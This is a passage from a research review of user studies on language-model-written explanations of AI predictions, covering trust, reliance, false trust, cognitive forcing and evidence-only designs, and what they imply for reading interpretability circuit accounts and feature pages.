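An explanation can improve one of these and leave the others unchanged, or make them worse.

### From numbers to a story

Most of the studies start from SHAP values. For a model with m input variables, these add up to the prediction:

prediction = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

φ₀ is a base level and φᵢ is the contribution of variable i. *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) gives an example from a model that predicts whether a football team will have the man of the match. The team's two goals contributed +0.134 to the prediction, and its eight shots, fewer than average, contributed −0.051. A language model turned a short table of such numbers into about ten sentences. It called the effect of the goals "logical" because scoring is a key factor in a team's performance.

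The SHAP value gives the direction and size of the effect but no reason for it. The language model supplied the reason from general knowledge because the prompt asked for one. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues therefore separate what they call assumptions, which the table can't confirm, from the narrative's claims that readers can check against the table (which variables mattered most, in which direction, and their values).

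They tried scoring assumptions by perplexity, which measures how unlikely a language model finds a sentence:

PPL = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(−1/N)

where pᵢ is the probability the language model gives to token i. "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". This can catch absurd claims, but it measures how ordinary a claim sounds. If a faulty model really had learned to treat exercise as unhealthy, the sentence with the better score would misdescribe it.

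### Do people prefer narratives?

Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write narratives from SHAP values. They asked it for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences that covered only the most important variables and ended with a summary. In one survey, 66 people without data science training judged such narratives to be convincing interpretations of a model's predictions 93.2% of the time. These people saw no SHAP plot, so the result doesn't show that narratives are more convincing than plots.

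In a different survey, 68 participants used both narratives and plots, and 79% preferred the narratives for ease of interpretation. About 72% preferred them for speed, although participants took 10.6% longer on average to answer questions with a narrative than with a plot.

Data scientists were less enthusiastic about the narratives for their own use. Of 36 who saw the narratives together with the plots and SHAP values, only 38.9% said the narratives made them more confident in their understanding, but 91.7% expected them to have that effect on a general audience. Five objected that the narratives made assumptions that might be wrong. In one sample narrative, GPT-4 wrote that a loan applicant lived in "their own house", although its input data listed the applicant as renting.

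Martens and colleagues also tested how much a story's appeal depends on knowledge of the model. They used photographs that an image classifier had misclassified, such as a lighthouse it had labelled a missile. Blurring the cloud in that picture changed the classification, so the cloud had mattered. An explanation that identifies such a change is called a counterfactual. The 82 participants wrote their own explanation of each mistake, then compared it with one by GPT-4.

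With information about which part of the picture had mattered, GPT-4 wrote explanations that people found at least as convincing as their own in 75.4% of cases. Without that information, the figure was still 66.8%, so GPT-4 could be nearly as convincing by guessing. People spent about five seconds judging each of its explanations, which leaves little time for checking. The abstract of the journal version of *Tell me a story!* reports that over 78% of a general audience found narratives based on counterfactuals from tables of data convincing.

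In a pilot study with 20 people, Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024), in *LLMs for XAI*, compared narratives directly with bar charts of the same SHAP values. Twelve participants preferred the narratives and four preferred the charts. The narratives also got higher average ratings on all the reported questions, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| What people rated | Narrative | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| Their own grasp of the algorithm | 4.44 | 4.07 |
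| Clarity | 4.55 | 3.57 |
| Amount of detail | 4.17 | 2.99 |
| Help in deciding when to trust the algorithm | 3.86 | 3.09 |

The rating for detail is surprising because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote each narrative from only three variables and their contributions. Sentences may seem more complete than a chart with three bars even when they contain little more information. Zytek and colleagues had also picked the narratives they rated best, so people saw the technique's best output.

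The preference for narratives may be specific to SHAP charts, which most people can't read, and may not extend to evidence they can read, such as documents. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 people checked factual claims with help from an AI system and could open the documents it had used. They overwhelmingly named the documents as their most useful source, whether or not they had also seen a written explanation. Those who said they relied more on the AI tended to use its explanations more, while those who relied on it less tended to use the documents. This is only an association, and people who already trusted the AI may have seen no need to open the documents.

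### Do people understand the model better?

Martens and colleagues compared narratives with plots by asking 68 participants questions with known answers about a model that assesses credit applicants. Each person answered every type of question once with a narrative and once with a plot.

| Question | Correct with narrative | Correct with plot |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary best explains this assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
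| How would a change in two variables affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |

The differences on the first two questions were statistically significant. The gap on the summary question was large partly because GPT-4 was told to end each narrative with a summary, which gave readers something very close to the answer. The question about changing two variables is better evidence, because people had to apply what they had read. But each question was about a different applicant, so part of any gap could come from some cases being harder than others.

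Participants also decided for themselves whether to approve the loan. Their decisions matched the model's 44.1% of the time with either format. There was no correct answer, so this shows only that the narratives didn't make people agree with the model more often. Someone can understand why a model rejected an applicant and still disagree with the decision.

Later work has more often measured how well people *feel* they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts and heatmaps from explanation tools, once alone and once with text by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. With the text, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the model's prediction rose by 0.26. The gains were larger among people who had used explanation tools less often. An earlier run with GPT-4o and 63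 other people gave similar results.

Nearly all of the rise in trust went along with the rise in perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues suggest that the text may have helped people understand, or may have sounded logical enough to give them an illusion of understanding. The researchers asked no questions with right answers, so they can't tell from their data which explanation is correct.

Some of the text also gave people a direct reason for trust. One of the seven images was a heatmap of a circuit board with a suspected defect. The text included a study result: such heatmaps raised the share of defects inspectors found from 82% to 93%. People who saw the heatmap alone weren't told this. This image had some of the largest gains in both perceived understanding and trust.

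### Do people make better decisions?

The largest of these experiments measured decisions. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, recruited 320 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. Half judged whether students would pass a course, and half judged whether people earned more than a certain income. For each of 20 judgements, participants saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw nothing else. The others also read an explanation by GPT-4o, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

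The explanations did not significantly change accuracy, but they did affect reliance. People followed predictions significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The increase was only marginally significant for the persuasive style, and people followed predictions less often with the extreme style than with the other two. Marusich and colleagues had expected reliance to keep rising and accuracy to fall as explanations became more persuasive, but neither happened.

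Higher reliance on a system that is usually right ought to improve accuracy. Whether it does depends on which predictions people start to follow. Let a be the share of predictions that are right, r the rate at which people follow right predictions and w the rate at which they follow wrong ones. With two possible answers,

accuracy = a · r + (1 − a) · (1 − w)

Suppose the AI's accuracy, a, is 0.7, and people without explanations follow 85% of its right predictions and 60% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is 71.5%. If explanations raise those rates to 88% and 67%, people follow the AI more often, but their accuracy is still 71.5% because the extra mistakes cancel out the extra correct answers.

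Marusich and colleagues analysed right and wrong predictions separately and found that reliance on wrong ones had risen at least as much as reliance on right ones. They had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. The accuracy result also does not rule out a small benefit. By the same formula, if both reliance rates rose by five points, accuracy would improve by two points, which would be hard to detect with 80 people per style of explanation.

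This exploratory evidence suggests that explanations made people slightly worse at knowing when to trust an algorithm, even though they were told after every judgement whether they had been right. By contrast, participants in Zytek and colleagues' study had felt that narratives helped them know when to trust the algorithm.

The experiment compared narratives with predictions that had no explanation, not with charts. GPT-4o explained its own predictions without SHAP values or any other measurement of how it had reached them, so the study is best read as a test of fluent justifications. Narratives based on accurate measurements might do better, but Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues in which explanations based on such measurements also often failed to improve decisions.

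Qu and colleagues found that their eight participants relied on the classifier more selectively once the researchers explained its predictive words. This may be because the explanations described patterns in the writing that people could look for in each review and weigh against their own ideas.

### A placebo test, with language models as judges

A narrative may also raise confidence simply by being there. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five experiments, with 2,730 judgements in total, using a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the narratives and also acted as the readers, so none of the judgements came from people.

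The judges always received the forecast and the data behind it. In the comparisons below, they also had the SHAP values, and only the narrative varied. The figures are the shares of correct answers.

| Task | Without narrative | With narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off a forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in the placebo experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how a forecast changes when its inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
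| Estimate an error after studying five solved examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. The judges did slightly better with narratives on several of the other tasks, and the margins of error were wide, so a modest benefit remains possible. The narratives also had little room to help, because the judges already had every number that the narratives described, and a language model may read a table as easily as prose. A person who struggles with the table could gain more from a narrative.

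In the placebo experiment, some judges received a narrative that GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 had written about a different week. Average confidence rose slightly, from 3.81 out of 5 with no narrative to 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence and its content did not matter. The evidence for this is limited, because the rise with the wrong narrative just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), and failing to find a difference between the two narratives does not prove that they had the same effect.

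The result for unreliable forecasts is stronger and more worrying. Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the records of past electricity use, for example by making consumption in winter weeks look unusually low. The forecasting model then produced misleading forecasts, and the SHAP values correctly showed how it had used the false data. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned those values into sensible-sounding prose without warning that the data looked odd. Because this prose was faithful to the SHAP values, it made the bad forecasts look normal, and judges who read it recognised half as many of them.

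### Charts can mislead in the same way

Numbers can also raise confidence without improving judgement. When judges in Lukassen and colleagues' study first estimated forecast errors, SHAP values and performance statistics raised their average confidence from 3.33 to 3.81. Adding a narrative raised it only slightly further, to 3.92. The numbers did not significantly improve accuracy either.

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) found a similar effect in people in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*. They built a deliberately unfair model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam, the US qualifying test for lawyers. It predicts that Black men will fail and that everyone else will pass. It is right 93.7% of the time, less often than a model that predicts a pass for everybody, which would be right 94.8% of the time.

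The 83 participants each reviewed eight candidates. One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about where the model came from. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third group saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. The added information was all accurate, but none of it showed how the model made its predictions.

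The group with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also reported more trust in the model than the group with the least information and were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out the rule completely.

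Correll and colleagues chose the information to mislead. They left out how much each variable affected the model's predictions, which would have exposed the model. By displaying every variable, they also encouraged people to assume that the model used them all. A tool for displaying features could unintentionally have the same effect. A page of histograms and example texts looks thorough, and a reader may not notice that it omits the feature's effect on the model's output.

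The experiment did not include a narrative, so it can't show which format misleads people more. It does suggest that readers can become falsely confident even when a tool shows them only data.

### How far does this carry over to circuits?

The explanations in these experiments covered a few numbers, a short text or a picture, whereas the Dallas graph had 1,182 features. A circuit account saves its reader much more work than a narrative about four SHAP values does, so it could improve understanding more. It also leaves more room for error, because someone has selected, named and grouped the features before writing it.

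Comprehension tests like those of Martens and colleagues would not detect such errors. In their study, the model's behaviour determined the correct answer to each question, but researchers studying a circuit often have only the account to mark answers against. A reader who repeated a false account would then get full marks. The test has to use evidence from outside the account, such as the result of an intervention on the model.

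Reliance also means something different for readers of a circuit account, who usually have no prediction to accept or reject. For them, overreliance means acting on a mechanism that the model doesn't use. For example, an engineer might suppress a group of features because of its label and make the model worse.

Truss and colleagues cite research suggesting that wrong explanations can do lasting damage. Incorrect explanations led people to adopt faulty reasoning, even when the advice itself was correct, and people kept using that reasoning after they stopped working with the AI. If the same happens with circuits, a mistaken account could keep influencing which experiments a researcher thinks of running long after its authors have corrected it.

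The readers differ too. Most participants in these studies were members of the public paid to do short online tasks, and the data scientists saw less benefit for themselves than for others. A researcher who reads attribution graphs every week may gain less from a narrative than a regulator would.

The experiment with corrupted electricity data is the closest parallel to circuits. An attribution graph can also misrepresent the model it describes, and a language model that summarises the graph accurately would make the misrepresentation easier to believe. The readers in the experiment were language models, so nobody yet knows how strong the effect is in people.

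Research on circuits has not filled these gaps. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* relies on automated measures for its claim that machine-made groups of features are as interpretable as human-made ones, and Arora and colleagues also had a language model score their descriptions. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gave human participants 30 minutes to explore the features of a model that sorts news articles, but it studied how they used a feature display and did not compare it with a written account.

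The Dallas example would suit a direct comparison because researchers have already carried out the interventions. One group of readers would get the features with their activating examples. A second would get the account in which the model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a third would get that account with the direct path from Dallas to Austin included. All three would predict the model's answer when someone suppresses the "Texas" features or replaces them with "California" ones, and say how sure they are. Comparing the number of confident wrong predictions in each group would show how much leaving out the direct path misleads readers, and whether people who read only the features avoid those errors.

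## Which designs let a reader check an account against the evidence?

A tool can help readers check an account by showing the evidence against it, asking them to guess before they see it, or linking each claim to its data. Researchers have used ordinary AI advice, such as exam answers and house prices, to test two-sided explanations, forced guesses and evidence without a verdict. Interactive graphs and tests on fresh data come from interpretability research, but the evidence for them is mostly about the methods and much less about how well people read the results.

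### Reasons for and against

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high school graduates to judge an AI's answers to questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They wanted people who could follow an explanation but probably could not solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong. There were five groups of 25, and each saw a different kind of explanation or none. The main measure was false trust:

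false trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

| Shown with the answer | False trust | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for and against | 40.9% | 46.9% | 67.7% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 41.9% | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| A summary of that text | 43.6% | 51.0% | 66.0% |
| Reasons for only | 43.9% | 58.0% | 74.0% |
| Nothing | 47.3% | 54.2% | 60.4% |

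The three-point gap in false trust between two-sided and one-sided explanations could easily be chance. Palod and colleagues did not test it, but their percentages correspond to 45 wrong answers out of 110 and 58 out of 132, and a simple comparison gives a p-value of about 0.6. They also write that reasoning texts and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation, but their table shows the highest false trust in the group that saw only the answer.

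People accepted wrong answers 46.9% of the time with two-sided explanations and 58.0% with one-sided ones (p = 0.017), which is better evidence for the two-sided design. This was one of 15 comparisons in the same analysis, so it needs repeating. People who saw both sides also accepted somewhat fewer right answers, and their overall accuracy was hardly different (60.4% compared with 58.0%, p = 0.46). They found the explanations less helpful, with 72% of ratings favourable compared with 83% for the one-sided version.

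A language model wrote the reasons against every answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. For one correct answer, it objected that someone might misapply a symmetry rule or make a mistake in the integration. Readers might soon learn to skip objections like these. A circuit account doesn't need invented objections because it can include real counter-evidence, such as the direct path from Dallas to Austin or the prompts on which an intervention failed.

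### Guessing before the answer appears

Cognitive forcing means interrupting quick acceptance so that people think before they decide. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one version, people made a choice first and could then revise it. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it.

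When the AI had the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion and explanation straight away followed it 64% of the time and chose correctly 8% of the time. With forcing, people followed it 48% of the time and chose correctly 27% of the time. People with no AI were right 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's mistakes. Forcing did not significantly reduce overreliance on the full decision, which included the replacement, and it made no difference to accuracy over all the questions. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly from each other, so the benefit can't be credited specifically to committing first.

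People found the forcing designs more complex, and on average they liked and trusted them slightly less, though not significantly. A tool company that chose its design by user ratings would probably drop them. But across all the designs, people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong. Forcing helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgements of violence risk. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing on AI-written plans, which, like circuit accounts, are a series of plausible steps. The 214 participants reviewed a plan and a draft, some of which contained deliberate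 errors. One group first looked for hidden assumptions in the plan, a second considered what would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

The assumptions group overlooked errors significantly less often than the what-if group, but neither differed significantly from the group that did neither exercise. Doing both exercises didn't help, although participants rated that version the most helpful. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, accuracy was lower with the assumptions exercise than with no exercise.

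The what-if exercise resembles asking a reader what the model would answer if someone suppressed the "Texas" features. Its poor results here are discouraging, but an interpretability tool has the advantage that it can make the change and show the reader the result.

### Evidence without a verdict

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes leaving out the tool's recommendation. In "evaluative AI", a person names the options and the tool supplies evidence for and against each. Miller thinks experts decide this way, settling on a few likely options and then looking for evidence that would support or rule out each one. The design is meant for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where people have time to explore. That description covers auditing a model but not browsing features on a website.

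Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 people who judged whether houses had a low, medium or high price. For each feature of a house, the tool calculated

weight of evidence = log [ P(feature | this price) ÷ P(feature | other prices) ]

Suppose 60% of high-priced houses have excellent construction, compared with 15% of the rest. The weight is the natural logarithm of 60/15, or about 1.4. A positive weight like this one counts as evidence for "high", and a negative weight counts against it.

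Le and colleagues showed one group the AI's predicted price with the evidence about that price, and another group the evidence about all three prices with no prediction. They counted anyone whose answer matched the prediction as following it, including people who hadn't seen it.

| | Prediction with its evidence | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong predictions | 73.9% | 53.3% |
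| Departed from right predictions | 17.8% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The small improvement in the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes, was statistically significant. The design suited this experiment because half of the AI's predictions were wrong. It led people to follow 20.6 fewer of every 100 wrong predictions, but also 6.6 fewer of every 100 right ones. If those rates held with a more accurate AI, the design would cause more errors than it prevented once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time.

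A third group saw the evidence about the predicted price but wasn't told which price it was about. They agreed with wrong predictions about as rarely as the group that saw evidence on all three prices, but they disagreed with correct ones 41% of the time and often ignored the evidence. A reader who sees activating examples from an unlabelled feature is in a similar position.

The design also doesn't protect anyone from bad evidence. For one house, all the evidence pointed to a "medium" price and every participant chose it, but the true price was high. Features that misrepresent a model would mislead readers in the same way, however neutrally a tool presented them.

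Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked at how much evidence people require before saying yes. Their 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Let H be the share of real themes a person accepts and F the share of false ones. Then

sensitivity d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold c = −½ · [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who accepts 80% of real themes and 40% of false ones has a sensitivity of 1.1 and a threshold of −0.29. Someone who accepts 60% and 20% has the same sensitivity and a threshold of +0.29. If half the themes are real, both are right 70% of the time, but the first person makes twice as many false accusations.

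Accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs. The three that included a recommendation lowered people's thresholds by 0.19 to 0.34 compared with having no AI, while evidence without a recommendation left them about the same. Knowing more about the task improved sensitivity but did not prevent the shift. A researcher who reads the label "Texas" before the examples may likewise accept it on weaker evidence, and expertise may not prevent this. Unlike in Le and colleagues' study, the evidence-only design was slow, taking people 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for a bare recommendation.

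Other work suggests the benefit depends on the setting. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) found that, in simulated medical emergencies, AI information without a recommendation did not significantly improve decisions compared with no AI, and adding a recommendation made no significant difference. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

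In *Just Following AI Orders*, participants decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. A biased algorithm's recommendations made them choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the algorithm's output appeared as a descriptive flag instead, their decisions stayed unbiased. An equivalent interpretability tool would print "this feature is active on passages about tests" and leave out "the model suspects a test".

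*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) brings the method closer to interpretability with a tool that shows which concepts in a photograph count for and against each possible skin cancer diagnosis. A tool for circuits could show two possible mechanisms side by side, such as two-step reasoning and recall from memory, and list the intervention results that support each.

### Accounts that open onto their data

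Readers will check an account only if checking takes little effort. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task. Palod and colleagues cite another experiment in which explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, while links to sources made them rely less on wrong ones. Both results come from studies of ordinary AI advice, not interpretability tools.

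Interactive attribution graphs apply the same idea to network internals, since readers can open the activating examples behind a feature. By August 2025 people had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. In their joint post, Lindsey and colleagues warn that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important circuits. A diagram without error nodes would look just as complete in those cases as in the others, so a tool should show the error nodes and draw them in proportion to their influence.

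The post measures coverage by the replacement score, the share of influence from the prompt to the output that passes through features rather than error nodes. A tool should label the coverage measure it shows, because the human-annotated Dallas graph scores far higher on completeness than on the replacement score.

Designers can also choose where to simplify, either by training transcoders to use very few features or by training them to use more and pruning the graph afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues found that combining the two gives the most coverage for a graph of a given size, and they estimate that a transcoder should start with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph needs. They recommend this for coverage, but it also helps readers, because a tool can let them restore a pruned feature with one click, but not one that training never produced.

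*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes newer displays that show more of the evidence. Neuronpedia's graphs for one small Qwen model now include attention nodes and show the main reasons each one attends from one position to another. Earlier graphs took these attention patterns as given. For a model trained on Python code, the site shows a neuron's strongest positive and negative activations side by side and labels them separately. One neuron responds to the keyword "for" in one direction and to the function "sorted" in the other, so a single label would have to be vague or leave one out.

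Weightpedia, a reference site for the same model, has the most demanding standard for an account. It sets one connection to zero, measures how much the model's predictions change on many examples, and displays examples from different bands of effect size. A connection counts as explained when someone can write a short program that correctly predicts when it matters. Anyone can run that program on new text and count its mistakes. Rules this precise may not exist for most features of a large language model, and the method takes a lot of computation and human effort for a single connection.

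### Hypotheses tested on fresh data

A tool can also use features only to suggest hypotheses, as researchers did with news headlines, and then test those hypotheses on new data to filter out most chance correlations. If 10,000 features are unrelated to an outcome, about 500 will still pass a 5% significance test, and a language model can write a sensible label for many of them. If researchers pick 20 of those 500 and test them on new data, only about one should pass.

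*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* gives two examples from work by Movva and colleagues in 2025. A feature labelled "mentions being surprised or shocked" correlated with higher engagement with news, and one labelled "mentions issues related to food safety" correlated with lower restaurant ratings. A reader could check the second claim by collecting new reviews, marking the ones that mention food safety and comparing their ratings with those of the other reviews.

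The text detectors apply a similar filter to a model's internals. The researchers kept only features whose labels predicted activation strength with a rank correlation above 0.7, trained a simple classifier on them, and tested it on text from sources absent from its training data. On one such test, the F1 score was 92.2 with or without the filter when they used an autoencoder they had trained further on this kind of text. With an unmodified autoencoder, the filter lowered the score from 88.9 to 80.9. An ordinary neural detector scored 75.2.

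Requiring readable labels therefore lowered performance by eight points in one case and not at all in the other. But the classifier uses the features' activations, not their labels, so its accuracy does not show that the named concepts distinguish human from machine writing. A student accused because of a label would want someone to mark essays for that concept by hand and test whether those marks still distinguish the two.

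For a circuit account, fresh data means new prompts and new interventions, with the groupings fixed beforehand. Outsiders lack the access to run either on a closed model.

### A feature page that asks first

The example page below combines several of these ideas. Its feature and numbers are all invented, and nobody has tested the page with readers. The feature is modelled on "Say (capital)", whose activations could be interpreted in two ways.

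The page opens without a label. It shows passages from the whole range of activation, including some where the feature is inactive:

| Passage, up to the word measured | Next word | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon is a large city, but it is not the | capital | 46 |
| In 1960 the government moved the | capital | 38 |
| The start-up needs more | capital | 19 |
| The capital of Peru is | Lima | 11 |
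| He flew from Cusco to | Lima | 0 |
| She painted the | door | 0 |

The reader writes a guess, says how sure they are and predicts whether the feature is active in four new passages. Only then does the page reveal two rival labels, which it has scored on the same 40 passages. It adds a label borrowed from an unrelated feature, so that the reader can see what a worthless label scores:

| Label | Active passages accepted | Inactive passages rejected | Balanced accuracy |
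|---|---|---|---|
| "about to say the word *capital*" | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 0.80 |
| "about to name a capital city" | 6 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 0.55 |
| Label from another feature | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 0.50 |

The page also lists the six active passages that the first label missed. Most contain weak activations just before the name of a capital, so the second label may describe something real.

Finally, the reader predicts what will happen when the page switches the feature off, and then sees the result. On "Lima is the", the probability of "capital" falls from 55% to 12%, while an equally large change in a random direction leaves it at 54%. On "The capital of Peru is", the probability of "Lima" falls only from 91% to 90%; if the second label were right, it would have dropped clearly. The reader can conclude that the feature is weakly active before the names of capitals but does little to produce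 them, at least on this prompt.

At three minutes per feature, the 21 features in the human-made Dallas account would take about an hour to check, which is reasonable for an auditor but too long for most other readers. Somebody also has to choose the rival labels, and if both are wrong, the better one will still look good by comparison. The page should therefore offer "neither" as an answer and score the reader's own guess on the same 40 passages.
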